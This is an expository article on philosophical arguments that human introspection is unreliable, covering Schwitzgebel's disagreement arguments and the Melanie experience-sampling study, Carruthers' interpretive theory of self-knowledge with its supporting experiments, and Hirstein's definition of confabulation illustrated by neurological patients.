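# The philosophical case that introspection is unreliable: Schwitzgebel, Carruthers and Hirstein

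## Schwitzgebel's case that we misjudge our own current experience

Introspection is whatever process people ordinarily use to judge what is now going on in their own minds. René Descartes made the classic case for trusting it in his *Meditations* (1641). He argued that he might be asleep and wrong about the light and heat around him, but that he could not be wrong that he seemed to see light and feel warm. On this view, people know their own minds better than they know the world. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that gives better knowledge of them than others can ordinarily have.

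A person may be good at answering some questions about their own mind and bad at answering others. "What is my experience like now?" is about phenomenology, which means what a person's conscious experience is like for that person. "What do I think or intend?" is about propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content, such as believing that it will rain. "Why did I do that?" is about causes, and many psychologists have doubted people's answers to it since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's experiments of the 1970s. Three philosophers have argued that people know their own minds less well than they suppose. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts our judgments about current experience, Peter Carruthers denies that we have direct access to our own thoughts, and William Hirstein explains how people sincerely assert things they have no grounds for.

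Schwitzgebel's doubt is the most surprising because most sceptics do not extend their doubts to current experience. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) presents his case, which he revised as chapter seven of his book *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2011). He thinks that a science of the mind needs introspection and that people do it badly. Earlier critics had accepted that people make momentary slips, and errors under stress or about fine detail. Schwitzgebel claims that people make large and lasting mistakes about the most basic features of their experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. Sometimes they reach no answer, which he also counts as unreliability. He takes no position on how introspection works, and he limits his claim to experience because he thinks people learn about their attitudes by different means.

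### Emotion, vision and thought

Schwitzgebel starts with emotion. He asks whether joy has one consistent feel or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether feeling angry is just feeling one's body aroused, as William James suggested. Few people can answer these questions as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has, though they have had emotions all their lives. Schwitzgebel does not think they merely lack the words, as a person might know the exact shade of a car but be unable to name it.

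As an example of outright error, Schwitzgebel describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but he is wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. The anecdote is weak evidence, since the anger may have been real but not conscious, or he may have felt it and mislabelled it. Schwitzgebel grants that a man with a self-image to protect is not reflecting in ideal conditions, but adds that people rarely judge their emotions in better ones. He also cites survey figures, though these concern happiness in general more than momentary feelings. In a 2007 Gallup poll, 98% of American respondents with household incomes over $75,000 reported being happy, yet about 10% of the population suffers from major depression in any given year.

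Vision is a stronger case, because physiology lets us partly check what people report. When Schwitzgebel asks people how much of a desk they see clearly at one moment, most say a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot. But the eye resolves shape and colour precisely only in the fovea, a central region that covers about 1 to 2 degrees of arc, or a thumbnail at arm's length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a test in which you draw a playing card without looking at it, hold it at arm's length just outside your field of view, fix your eyes on a point ahead, and slowly bring the card inwards. Most people are amazed at how near the centre it must come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

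The card test measures what people can detect in the periphery, but background knowledge might still make the periphery look sharp to them. Schwitzgebel therefore also asks people to let their eyes roam over a book cover while attending to the parts they are not looking at. Most people who try this conclude that clarity falls off within a few degrees of the centre, and they admit that they were wrong before. He thinks they made the mistake because they looked directly at each object, such as a stapler or a pen, when they wondered whether it was clear. They found each one clear and concluded that everything was clear at once. This evidence comes from informal conversations with Schwitzgebel, who already held the view and says he hopes he did not browbeat anyone.

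His remaining case is thought. Thinking often comes with images or silent words, and philosophers disagree about whether there is also something it is like to think, beyond these. In 2002 David Chalmers and David Hoy ran a summer seminar for philosophers of mind in Santa Cruz, California, and gave a week to questions of this kind. At the end of the week, seventeen participants voted that thought has its own phenomenology and eight voted that it does not. As Schwitzgebel recalls, only he and Maja Spener said they did not know. The participants were professionals who had examples in their own minds all day, yet they disagreed in a way nobody would expect them to disagree about whether the seminar room contained a table.

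### The argument from disagreement

Schwitzgebel does not have to know who is right about the desk or about thought. If careful people contradict each other, some of them are wrong. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People who reflect carefully and sincerely reach very different judgments about basic features of their current experience.
2. The differences are large, and they concern the experience itself and not just the words for it.
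3. Both sides reach their judgments by ordinary introspection.
4. People's experiences do not differ in a way that would make both sides right.
5. So ordinary introspection, even in good conditions, often leads to large errors about basic features of experience.

One could reply that people's experiences really do differ that much. Schwitzgebel answers that the rest of human biology doesn't vary so widely. Livers, for example, differ in size but not in what they are basically made of. If one person had a hundred degrees of visual clarity and another had two, he would expect some trace of this in their eyes or their scores on acuity tests, and he sees none. This presumption is reasonable but not conclusive. Synaesthetes, who experience colours when they see numbers or hear tones, do differ from other people in the structure of their experience, and it is harder to say what test would reveal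 that someone lacks a phenomenology of thought. His argument is stronger for vision, because the same person gives both answers a few minutes apart.

A subtler reply is that people's experiences are alike until they introspect, and that introspecting then changes them. Everyone's report could then be true at the moment they made it. Schwitzgebel finds the consequences too hard to accept. Introspection would reveal little about ordinary, unexamined experience. People who take back an earlier judgment would have been right both times, without noticing that their experience had changed. And people who report a wide area of clear vision should see better at the edges while they introspect, which he doubts.

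### Why certainty comes so easily

Schwitzgebel accepts that some judgments about one's own mind cannot be false, since anyone who thinks "I am thinking" is thinking, but he does not credit introspection for this. Someone who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore is also bound to be right, because semaphore requires holding two flags. The thought "I am thinking" would be just as true if a stroke had caused it. The guarantee is also limited, since someone can think "I'm not angry" or "my visual field is clear to the edges" and be wrong.

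Another defence is that claims about experience are only claims about how things appear, which nobody can be wrong about. Schwitzgebel replies that "appears" has two senses. In the epistemic sense, it expresses a cautious opinion and describes no experience, as in "It appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat". In the phenomenal sense, it describes how something looks, as in "The top line appears longer", said of a drawing that the speaker knows to be an illusion. A sincere speaker can hardly be wrong about which opinion they are inclined to hold, but they can be wrong about how something looks. Shown a perfect cross and told that one of its lines may look longer than the other, people hesitate and change their minds.

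Schwitzgebel grants that some introspective judgments are very hard to get wrong, such as the judgment that one is in severe pain, or is experiencing red while looking straight at a bright red object. But "There is a book in my hands" is equally hard to get wrong, so these cases do not show that introspection is more reliable than perception. The possibility of dreaming, which Descartes used to cast doubt only on the senses, may threaten both. A dreamer who mistakes a seal for her sister might also wrongly judge that she is experiencing red. Introspection limited to bright colours and severe pains also could not answer the questions that philosophers and psychologists want it to answer.

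Schwitzgebel guesses that people are so confident anyway because nobody ever corrects them. Someone who misjudges the height of a step finds out at once, but may never find out that they have misjudged the width of their clear vision, and confidence grows without feedback. He concludes that Descartes "had it quite backwards". Schwitzgebel is surer that his burrito contains cheese than of what it tastes like, and he suspects that he partly infers a "cheesy" taste from knowing the cheese is there.

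The rest of *Perplexities of Consciousness* adds more cases. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, many Americans believed that they dreamed in black and white. The films and photographs of the time explain this belief better than any likely change in dreaming does. People also differ greatly in how vivid they say their mental images are, but there is little sign of corresponding differences in the imagery itself. Most people do not realise that they can echolocate to a modest degree, hearing something of the shape and position of silent objects from the way sound reflects off them. For the book's last chapter, Schwitzgebel (2009) lent beepers to five people and collected reports of their experience at random moments with their eyes closed. The reports varied greatly, and one person denied having any visual experience in any sample, even of blackness.

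### Bad observation or bad inference

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel agrees that people understand their experience poorly, but he blames their reasoning. In the desk example, the observer correctly notes a clear experience each time the eyes land on something, and then wrongly infers that the whole wide field is clear. This is a faulty induction from a biased sample. Deciding whether all joys have a common feel also requires generalising, and nobody faults eyesight for not revealing what all chairs have in common.

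Kriegel thinks that introspection without the inferences is about as reliable as smell. He imagines creatures whose only external sense is a human sense of smell. They can tell a muffin from a brick, but their scholars may argue for decades over whether forest gardenias have a scent of their own. They ought to conclude that the question is hard and keep trusting their noses for easier ones. Kriegel's *A hesitant defense of introspection* (2013) answers more fully what he calls Schwitzgebel's Challenge, the charge that the study of mind needs introspection but cannot trust it. *Introspection, Seriously*, a short statement of his view, sets a low standard for reliability. Introspection need not be infallible, but people must be more likely to have an experience if they report it, and more likely to report it if they have it.

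Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, answered that this concedes nearly everything. Knowledge of the world through smell alone would be sketchy, and few defenders of introspection in earlier centuries would have settled for introspection that was no better. Kriegel's conditions require only that reports and experiences be positively correlated, however weakly. Suppose people who report a certain experience have it 4% of the time, and people who do not report it have it 2% of the time. The conditions would be met, yet 96% of the reports of that experience would be wrong.

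Schwitzgebel had argued in *Introspection, What?* (2011) that introspection is not a single mechanism. Each judgment comes from a shifting mix of processes, so there may be no pure act of observation to separate from inference and defend as reliable. Part of this disagreement is about what the word "introspection" means. Kriegel does weaken the claim that we are bad at noticing experience. He does less to show that people's reports are reliable, because a person gives a researcher the finished judgment, including its inferences, and usually cannot tell which parts they inferred.

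In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, written for the same symposium, Declan Smithies grants for the sake of argument that introspective judgments are unreliable but still defends a kind of privileged access. A person fooled by a perfect hologram has good evidence for a false belief, which Smithies calls a brute error. A person threatened with a red-hot poker and then touched with an ice cube may believe that they feel burning heat. The cold sensation is excellent evidence to the contrary, but they fail to base their belief on it. This is a basing error, and Smithies holds that introspection allows only errors of this kind, because the experience is itself the evidence. Schwitzgebel objects that the thesis is true by definition. If two camps reflect with equal care and one happens to be right, it helps nobody to say that only the lucky camp had justification. Smithies can reply that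 even the lucky camp may fail to use the justification it has, but then neither camp's belief is justified, which is close to the sceptic's conclusion.

Spener looks for introspection in everyday skills. People focus binoculars until the blur goes and order about as much food as they can eat. If these skills depend on judging blur and hunger correctly, those judgments must be fairly good. Schwitzgebel finds this argument attractive but wonders whether the skills need introspection at all. A camera focuses itself without introspection, and a diner may go by the time of day and the state of their stomach. He also admits to her that he is unsure how sceptical to be. Bayne (2015) observes in *Introspective Insecurity* that optimists about introspection often grant that it can be very hard, and that pessimists often trust it in some domains.

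### Melanie and the beeper

If inference and preconception cause much of the error in introspective reports, a careful interviewer might be able to keep them out. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades on a method meant to do this, descriptive experience sampling (DES). After giving opposing papers at a conference in Tucson, he and Schwitzgebel decided to try the method together on someone with no stake in their dispute. *Describing Inner Experience?* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel 2007) contains their interviews with this subject, whom they call Melanie, and their running disagreement about what to believe.

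A DES subject carries a beeper that goes off at random during an ordinary day. At each beep she notes whatever was in her experience just before it. After about six beeps, and within 24 hours, she goes through them with an interviewer, who tries to keep her focused on what was actually present in her experience at those moments. Both try to "bracket", or set aside, their theories and general beliefs about what experience is like. The cycle repeats over several days so that the subject gets better at it. Melanie gave interviews on six days.

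At her first beep, she was at home with a chair her university had sent her. She had found a family-tree form taped underneath for recording who would inherit it, and she was thinking how funny it was to plan this for a chair that had arrived fifteen minutes earlier. Under questioning, she said the thought came as an inner voice, female and lower in pitch than her own, which she heard more than spoke. It felt unhurried, though she believed it went faster than speech. A pale, rosy-yellow glow, which she associated with finding things funny, came with it and filled her head on all sides. She was not aware of the paper in her hands or of her smile until after the beep.

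Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel both doubted parts of Melanie's reports. Hurlburt noticed that she gave the words of her inner voice in the past tense when the present would have fit the moment, and he thought this meant she was probably not reporting exactly what had occurred. He also discounted her claim that her thoughts always come in this special voice, and her later samples undermined that claim. In his experience, people's general claims about their inner lives are often false, and subjects stop making them as they learn the method. Schwitzgebel suspected that Melanie had been misled by her own metaphor of a glow. Hurlburt disagreed because other subjects have told him that literal colours accompany their emotions, and they can specify the shade.

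They also disagreed about whether Melanie visually experienced the paper she was holding. Hurlburt's subjects usually describe only one or a few things in experience at a time. Schwitzgebel thought that Melanie might have seen the paper and immediately forgotten it. When he beeped a few people who knew in advance that he would ask about visual experience, they reported having it in the vast majority of samples taken with their eyes open. What subjects are asked seems to change what they report. In the end, Schwitzgebel was tentatively willing to believe that Melanie had a thought with roughly the content she reported, with some amusement, around the time of the beep. Hurlburt hardly trusted this particular report more than Schwitzgebel did. He wrote that much of what people say on the first day may be untrue, and he treats the first interview mainly as training.

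Hurlburt thinks that, after training, the method yields faithful descriptions of the main features of particular moments. His best evidence is the case of a subject called Fran, which Piccinini recounts in his review of *Describing Inner Experience?*. Her reports led Hurlburt to suppose that she could have several mental images at once. He drew predictions from this and confirmed them, then learned that she watched three televisions at the same time and counted money while holding an unrelated conversation. Such unusual behaviour is the kind of evidence that Schwitzgebel had asked for from anyone who claims that people's experiences differ deeply, and even he seems to have found the case persuasive. Nobody ran a comparable check on Melanie. Piccinini adds that K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon found delayed reports of thinking to be generally consistent with reports made during a task,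 though less detailed, which reduces but does not remove the worry about the 24-hour gap.

Schwitzgebel's remaining doubts concern memory and reconstruction. When Melanie described a beep in her bathroom, he asked whether she might have noticed the cold floor only afterwards and inferred that she must have been feeling it. She had tried hard to report only the moment of the beep, but that does not show she succeeded. He compared DES reports to eyewitness testimony, which can be confident and detailed but wrong. Weisberg, in his review of *Describing Inner Experience?*, traces much of the disagreement between Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel to what each wants to know. Hurlburt thinks pressing subjects on small details is a serious mistake that helped ruin the introspective psychology of a century ago. But those details include whether emotion is more than bodily feeling and whether thought can occur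 without images, the questions Schwitzgebel cares about most.

Schwitzgebel remained unconvinced by DES, with a guarded hope that it or some successor might one day justify introspective reports. Hurlburt remained confident that his method can isolate the errors Schwitzgebel describes, and said that he knew of no better one. He is still working on it. For a workshop in April 2026, he offered a DES interview instead of a paper, with everyone present as interviewers (Hurlburt 2026, *Participation in and Discussion of Descriptive Experience Sampling*). Weisberg thinks the reports need outside support from behaviour or brain scans, and Fran's case suggests that such support is sometimes available.

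The result that bears most directly on the Santa Cruz vote is the hardest to support with outside evidence. Many of Hurlburt's subjects report what he calls unsymbolized thinking, in which they have a thought with definite content but can find no words or images. Taken at face value, these reports favour the seventeen. Schwitzgebel is not sure that the subjects all mean the same thing, and Carruthers, who holds that we know our own thoughts only by interpretation, explains the reports differently.

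## Carruthers' theory that we know our own thoughts by interpretation

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that people find out what they are judging, wanting or deciding in much the same way as they find out what others think. Gilbert Ryle made a similar claim in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Carruthers bases his version on evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Most philosophers have instead thought that people know their own current thoughts easily, and in a way that nobody else could.

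In psychology, "mindreading" is the ordinary capacity to attribute mental states to people, usually from what they do and say. According to Carruthers' interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory, a single mindreading faculty supplies almost all our knowledge of propositional attitudes, including our own. It works only from sensory information, which covers what a person sees, hears and feels in their body, as well as their mental images and inner speech. This information does not itself identify the person's beliefs or intentions, so the faculty has to interpret it. It uses the same tacit principles for everyone, such as that people know what they have seen and prefer what they choose. People have extra evidence about themselves, because nobody else can hear their inner speech. But Carruthers holds in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that they interpret this evidence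 just as they would interpret another person's words.

### From an inner sentence to a belief

The philosopher Jordi Fernandez objected that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, though he has never done anything he could interpret as a sign of this belief. Carruthers replied that when someone asks, the question goes to memory as a question about Jupiter, not about oneself. On his account, memory supplies an answer, or the materials for a quick inference, and the systems that produce speech turn it into a sentence, spoken aloud or silently, such as "There are no clowns on Jupiter." The thinker hears this sentence and understands it as they would someone else's speech. The mindreading faculty takes it as a sincere statement and not, say, a line from a play, and so forms a new belief, "I believe that there are no clowns on Jupiter." Even a person who answers "I believe that there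 are none" comes to know that they believe it by hearing themselves say it, not by looking inward first.

Fernandez also asked how people could learn that their inner speech is a good guide to their beliefs, unless they had some other way to check those beliefs. Carruthers replied that we have no independent check on our friends' beliefs either. We take most of what people say at face value, and this gives us knowledge as long as the process is generally reliable. He thinks it is especially reliable for inner speech. If someone has been thinking about money and says inwardly "I need to go to the bank", the thought behind the sentence has already activated the idea of a financial bank, so they are unlikely to take "bank" to mean a riverbank.

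If people interpret themselves, it is puzzling that self-knowledge feels so direct. Carruthers explains this feeling by two rules of inference that he thinks are part of the mindreading faculty:

1. If someone thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it.
2. If someone thinks they are not in a mental state, they are not in it.

These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding other people, who usually describe their own states correctly. When people apply them to themselves, the rules leave no room for error or ignorance. The rules also cut interpretation short. People sometimes notice that a friend's remark was ambiguous and wonder what she meant, but they accept the first reading of their own inner speech, so they rarely notice that they are interpreting it.

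Carruthers consulted experts on ancient Chinese and Indian philosophy and concluded that people everywhere who reflect on self-knowledge come to think of it roughly as Descartes did. The philosopher Dominic Murphy doubted this, because people often ask each other "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers takes that as a question about sincerity. Alex Byrne, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the two rules might explain why people think they cannot be wrong about their own minds, but someone can give up that idea and still have other reasons to believe in direct access.

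Carruthers also concludes that hardly any propositional attitudes are conscious. An inner sentence is conscious, but it is distinct from the judgment that produced it, and the thinker learns of that judgment only by interpreting the sentence. If a conscious thought must be one that a person knows about without interpretation, then people almost never consciously judge or decide anything, and only hear themselves say that they have. A critic can reject this requirement and hold that saying a sentence inwardly and understanding it is already conscious thinking.

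### Stockings and a job applicant

Carruthers draws on decades of psychology, much of it going back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

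Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to know where such explanations come from. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The experimenters then compared the readers' explanations with these outsiders' guesses and with the true effects of the details:

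| Rating | Correlation of readers' explanations with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' explanations with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers' answers were nearly the same as the outsiders' and no more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common-sense theories about what influences people. The readers were right about intelligence because common sense is right about what makes someone seem intelligent. On this view, a correct explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

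These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares only five pairs of group averages, which show little about whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

A larger problem is that Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about an attitude itself, while *Telling More Than We Can Know* is about why people chose or judged as they did. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the right-hand pair of stockings and still be right that she prefers it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a re-examination of the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper object of introspection.

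### The essay experiments

Carruthers finds such cases in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their own views. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenter leads some to think they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, the students who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition, or even support. The others' reported views do not change, though their arguments are typically just as good.

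According to Carruthers, the free writers' mindreading faculties register that they have freely done something bad, and the writers feel bad about it. When they see the questionnaire, they rehearse possible answers and choose the one that feels best. They hear themselves say they do not much mind a fee rise, they believe it, and the bad feeling goes away. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, and that should make them feel worse.

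Murphy objected that the students may really have changed their minds, in which case their reports are true. People can change their minds without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Goethals and Reckman in which a persuasive student argued high-school pupils out of their opinions on busing for racial integration. The pupils who had favoured busing remembered, when asked afterwards, having opposed it.

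Carruthers' answer to Murphy depends on the order of the questions. Essay writers reduce their discomfort with whichever question comes first. If the experimenter first asks how important tuition fees are, they call the issue unimportant, though they rated it highly a few weeks earlier. They then report the same opposition to a fee rise as before. So the new opinion about fees seems not to exist until someone asks for it. Murphy would have to suppose that asking the question replaces one belief with another, and Carruthers says nobody has explained how it could.

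This evidence is weaker now than it was in 2011. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants had a high degree of choice about writing an essay against their own views, some had little choice, and some wrote a neutral essay. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups, though people who wrote against their own views did differ from those who wrote the neutral essay.

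Carruthers' argument needs a difference between the free writers and the others, and that difference failed to appear. If only the free writers had changed their answers, the change could not be explained by their persuading themselves with the good arguments they wrote down, since the others wrote equally good ones. Without that difference, self-persuasion is again a natural explanation, and it would make the new reports true. Carruthers could reply that what matters is how free people feel, which an experimenter may not fully control. He can also still cite the results about the order of questions, but they come from the same kind of experiment.

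### Could people do both?

Many who accept this research think that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes introspect. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a theory of this kind, as does Alvin Goldman. Carruthers objects that they cannot say when people do one and when they do the other. The mistakes in the experiments often concern ordinary thoughts that people had just had and should have been attending to, where introspection should work if it ever does. The ISA theory implies that people go wrong about themselves when they have cues that would mislead them about someone else, and Carruthers thinks the experiments show this pattern. The ISA theory is also simpler, because everyone already accepts that people have a mindreading faculty and sometimes turn it on themselves.

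Georges Rey replied that mistakes do not prove that an ability is missing. People who are watching one thing often fail to see another in plain view, but they are not blind. He proposed that the mind tags its thoughts internally, much as a computer marks files by type, and that people can read these tags but often neglect them. His best example is a man lying awake at night when an image of a quarrel with a neighbour comes to mind. The image would fit resentment, guilt, shame or mere irritation, yet the man knows which he feels.

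Carruthers suggests that the man can draw on slight movements of his face and body, and that the image may itself present the neighbour's remark as wrong or threatening. He also points out that nobody has measured how accurate people are in such moments. He compares the tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden that vanish when anyone looks for them. The complaint is fair, because a theory that relies on tags can explain any mistake as inattention. But it is just as speculative to say that the man tells guilt from shame by movements of his face, and Rey's example remains the hardest one for Carruthers.

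### How the predictions have fared

Carruthers makes six main predictions, which Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, reviewed ten years after Carruthers first proposed the theory:

- People never attribute an attitude to themselves without a sensory cue.
- Children learn to attribute a given mental state to themselves and to others together.
- Disorders that impair one of these abilities also impair the other, and both abilities use the same brain regions.
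- Without training, people monitor their own attitudes rather poorly, and they control them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing what they want to remember.
- Cues that would mislead people about someone else's attitudes also mislead them about their own.
- Animals can attribute a mental state to themselves if and only if they can attribute it to others.

Hurlburt's subjects seem to contradict the claim about sensory cues when they report unsymbolized thinking, which has no words or images. Carruthers answers that there were cues and the subjects missed them. The words or images may have come just before or after the beep, they may have been too brief to remember, or the beep may have erased them. He adds that some subjects never report such thinking and others later take their reports back. These explanations are possible, but they make the claim very hard to test, because any subject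 who finds no cue may have missed one.

The evidence about children is mixed. According to Carruthers, children understand other people's false beliefs by about eighteen months but not their own until they are four, which does not fit the prediction well. The earlier age comes from experiments that do not require speech, and some attempts to repeat them have failed or only partly succeeded. In tests that use speech, children understand both at about four, as the theory requires. So the failed replications may weaken Carruthers' theory less than the infant findings would if they held up.

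The best new support for the theory comes from research on autism. Nicholson and colleagues (2019), who included Carruthers, tested autistic and non-autistic people on mindreading and on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. In both groups, people who did worse at mindreading also did worse at explicitly judging their own uncertainty. Mindreading scores were unrelated to performance on tasks where people only had to use their uncertainty to guide their choices, and autistic people did these tasks as well as non-autistic people. A single faculty for understanding both other people's minds and our own would explain this pattern. Two faculties that both depend on some further skill could also explain it, so the result supports the theory but doesn't prove it.

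Other cases are harder for the theory to explain. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2014) discusses a patient whose hands both made inappropriate movements. The patient denied intending the left hand's movements but said they had intended the right hand's. It is unclear why one mindreading faculty, whether healthy or damaged, would interpret the two hands' movements so differently. Rimkevičius, who defends the theory, calls the case difficult and says rival theories have trouble explaining it too. He also concedes that experiments from 2016 and 2017 suggest that great apes understand others' false beliefs, while there is no evidence that they understand their own. He proposes giving the theory's prediction about animals less weight than its predictions about people.

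### Confidence and privilege

Carruthers says that people feel as if they are introspecting when they confabulate, which roughly means sincerely asserting things without good grounds. In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) dispute this. People usually report their current thoughts quickly and confidently, but many confabulators hesitate. One man, who had tolerated unusually strong electric shocks because he attributed their effects to a pill, began his explanation with "Gee, I don't really know". People who act on a hypnotic suggestion often say "I don't know" before they offer a reason. If confabulation feels different from ordinary self-knowledge, it may come from a different process.

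Fiala and Nichols admit that these are anecdotes and that the question needs controlled studies. The people in their examples are also explaining why they did something, and people may well be less sure of their reasons than of their opinions. Carruthers could accept the difference in confidence and explain it by the quality of the evidence. A clear inner sentence is easier to interpret than a strange action under hypnosis, and people also hesitate when they explain other people's strange actions. Still, the objection removes one of his reasons for thinking that ordinary self-reports and confabulations have the same source.

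One of Byrne's minor criticisms concerns how much would change if the theory were true. We could know our own minds by interpretation and still know them better than anyone else does, because we have more evidence about ourselves. Direct access could also be unreliable, just as eyesight can be direct but poor. So Byrne thinks the theory rules out infallibility, which few philosophers still believe in, but leaves room for a good deal of privileged access.

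Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable, and he regards it as an open question whether people know their own attitudes better than other people's. But he denies that self-knowledge has a special source, or an authority that others cannot normally challenge. He also warns that more evidence does not always lead to better conclusions. The title *The Opacity of Mind* sounds more pessimistic about self-knowledge than the theory requires.

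Byrne also defends a way of knowing one's beliefs that needs no interpretation. To find out whether you believe that whales are mammals, you consider whether they are, and from "Whales are mammals" you infer "I believe that whales are mammals". Carruthers objects that the first step must be either an inner sentence, which needs interpreting, or a silent judgment, which some inner sense would have to detect. Byrne replies that people reason from their beliefs all the time without detecting them. Someone who hears the kettle whistle concludes that the water is boiling without first noticing their own belief that the kettle is whistling. This reply is strong, since Carruthers can ask for evidence that people make the inference silently but has not shown that doing so is impossible.

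### Where Carruthers and Schwitzgebel part

Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states. In the preface to *The Opacity of Mind*, he calls our awareness of seeing, hearing and imagining "relatively unproblematic" and says he will discuss it only in passing. On his account, the mindreading faculty receives sensory input, so when a person sees a red tomato, the faculty can produce the judgment "I am seeing a red tomato" without interpreting anything. Byrne thinks this makes knowing that we see something look too easy, because a person could also learn by touch that there is a red tomato in front of them, so they need something more to know that they see it.

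Schwitzgebel finds some of the grossest errors in this supposedly easy area, such as people's belief that they see a square foot of desk clearly all at once. He and Carruthers can agree about the tomato, because Schwitzgebel grants that people are rarely wrong about seeing bright red when they look straight at it. But someone can know that they see a tomato without knowing how much of the table around it looks clear, and Carruthers' account does not explain how anyone would get that right.

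Such errors would not by themselves undermine the ISA theory, because the mindreading faculty uses the sensory information itself, not the person's opinions about it. Melanie could understand her inner sentence about the chair even if she was wrong that she heard it more than spoke it. Unsymbolized thinking does pose a problem, because Carruthers has to say that trained subjects often fail to report words and images they had experienced a moment earlier. Schwitzgebel suspected the same of Melanie when he proposed that she had seen the paper in her hands and immediately forgotten it.

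## Hirstein's account of confabulation and self-deception

Carruthers explains why healthy people do not notice that they are interpreting themselves. William Hirstein, a philosopher who has also run experiments with neurological patients, asks a similar question about people who calmly insist on plainly untrue things, such as that a paralysed arm can move. His answer appears in *Brain Fiction* (2005), the first book-length study of confabulation. Most of the patients he discusses are wrong about their past or their bodies rather than their own minds. They matter to the case against introspection because they are sincere and certain, yet have no source of knowledge for what they say.

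### From false memories to ill-grounded claims

In the early 1900s, German neurologists used the word "Konfabulationen" for the false memories reported by patients with the severe amnesia now called Korsakoff's syndrome. A patient asked what he did yesterday may say he was at the office doing the year-end inventory, though he retired twenty years ago. On this older definition, a confabulation is a false report about a memory.

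Hirstein, in his *Introduction* to a 2009 collection on confabulation, rejects all three parts of the definition, which are that confabulations are false, that they are verbal reports, and that they concern memory. They need not be false, because a patient who has named the wrong day four times and then happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday is still confabulating. They need not be verbal, because researchers have also found confabulation in what patients draw or point to. And many have no connection with memory, even in Korsakoff's syndrome, where patients often make up their answers on the spot. Hirstein also thinks the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's description of confabulation as "honest lying" is too broad, since it would cover every honest mistake.

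His own definition has six conditions:

1. The person makes a claim. Pointing and drawing count as well as speech.
2. The person believes it. This excludes lies and jokes.
3. The thought behind the claim is ill-grounded. This replaces falsity and reflects the fault that produced the claim.
4. The person does not know that the thought is ill-grounded. This reflects a second fault, the failure to catch the thought and reject it.
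5. The person should know. If their brain were working properly, they would not make the claim.
6. The person is confident. Hirstein has in mind the serene certainty of many patients.

### The patients

Hirstein wants the definition to unite conditions that doctors usually treat as separate. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, which most often follows a lifetime of heavy drinking, keep their general knowledge but may remember nothing of the day before. People with Anton's syndrome are at least partly blind and insist that they can see. Others deny that they are paralysed, usually in the first days after a right-hemisphere stroke has disabled the left arm. If a doctor asks such a patient to touch his nose with her left hand, she may say that her arthritis prevents her, or that she has touched it and even saw her hand move.

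Split-brain patients most resemble the people Carruthers describes, because they confabulate about their own reasons. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In one experiment, researchers showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow. When asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

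Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these patients, proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constructs explanations from whatever information it has. Hirstein (2000), in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, accepts that this could explain where the answer comes from, but it does not explain why the patient fails to notice that the answer is baseless.

Patients who deny their paralysis have a motive to pretend they are healthy, so V. S. Ramachandran tested whether they believed their denials. He offered them $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. They all chose the shoe and failed. Patients who acknowledged the same paralysis chose the bulb. People who secretly knew they could not use one arm would have had no reason to give up the $5.

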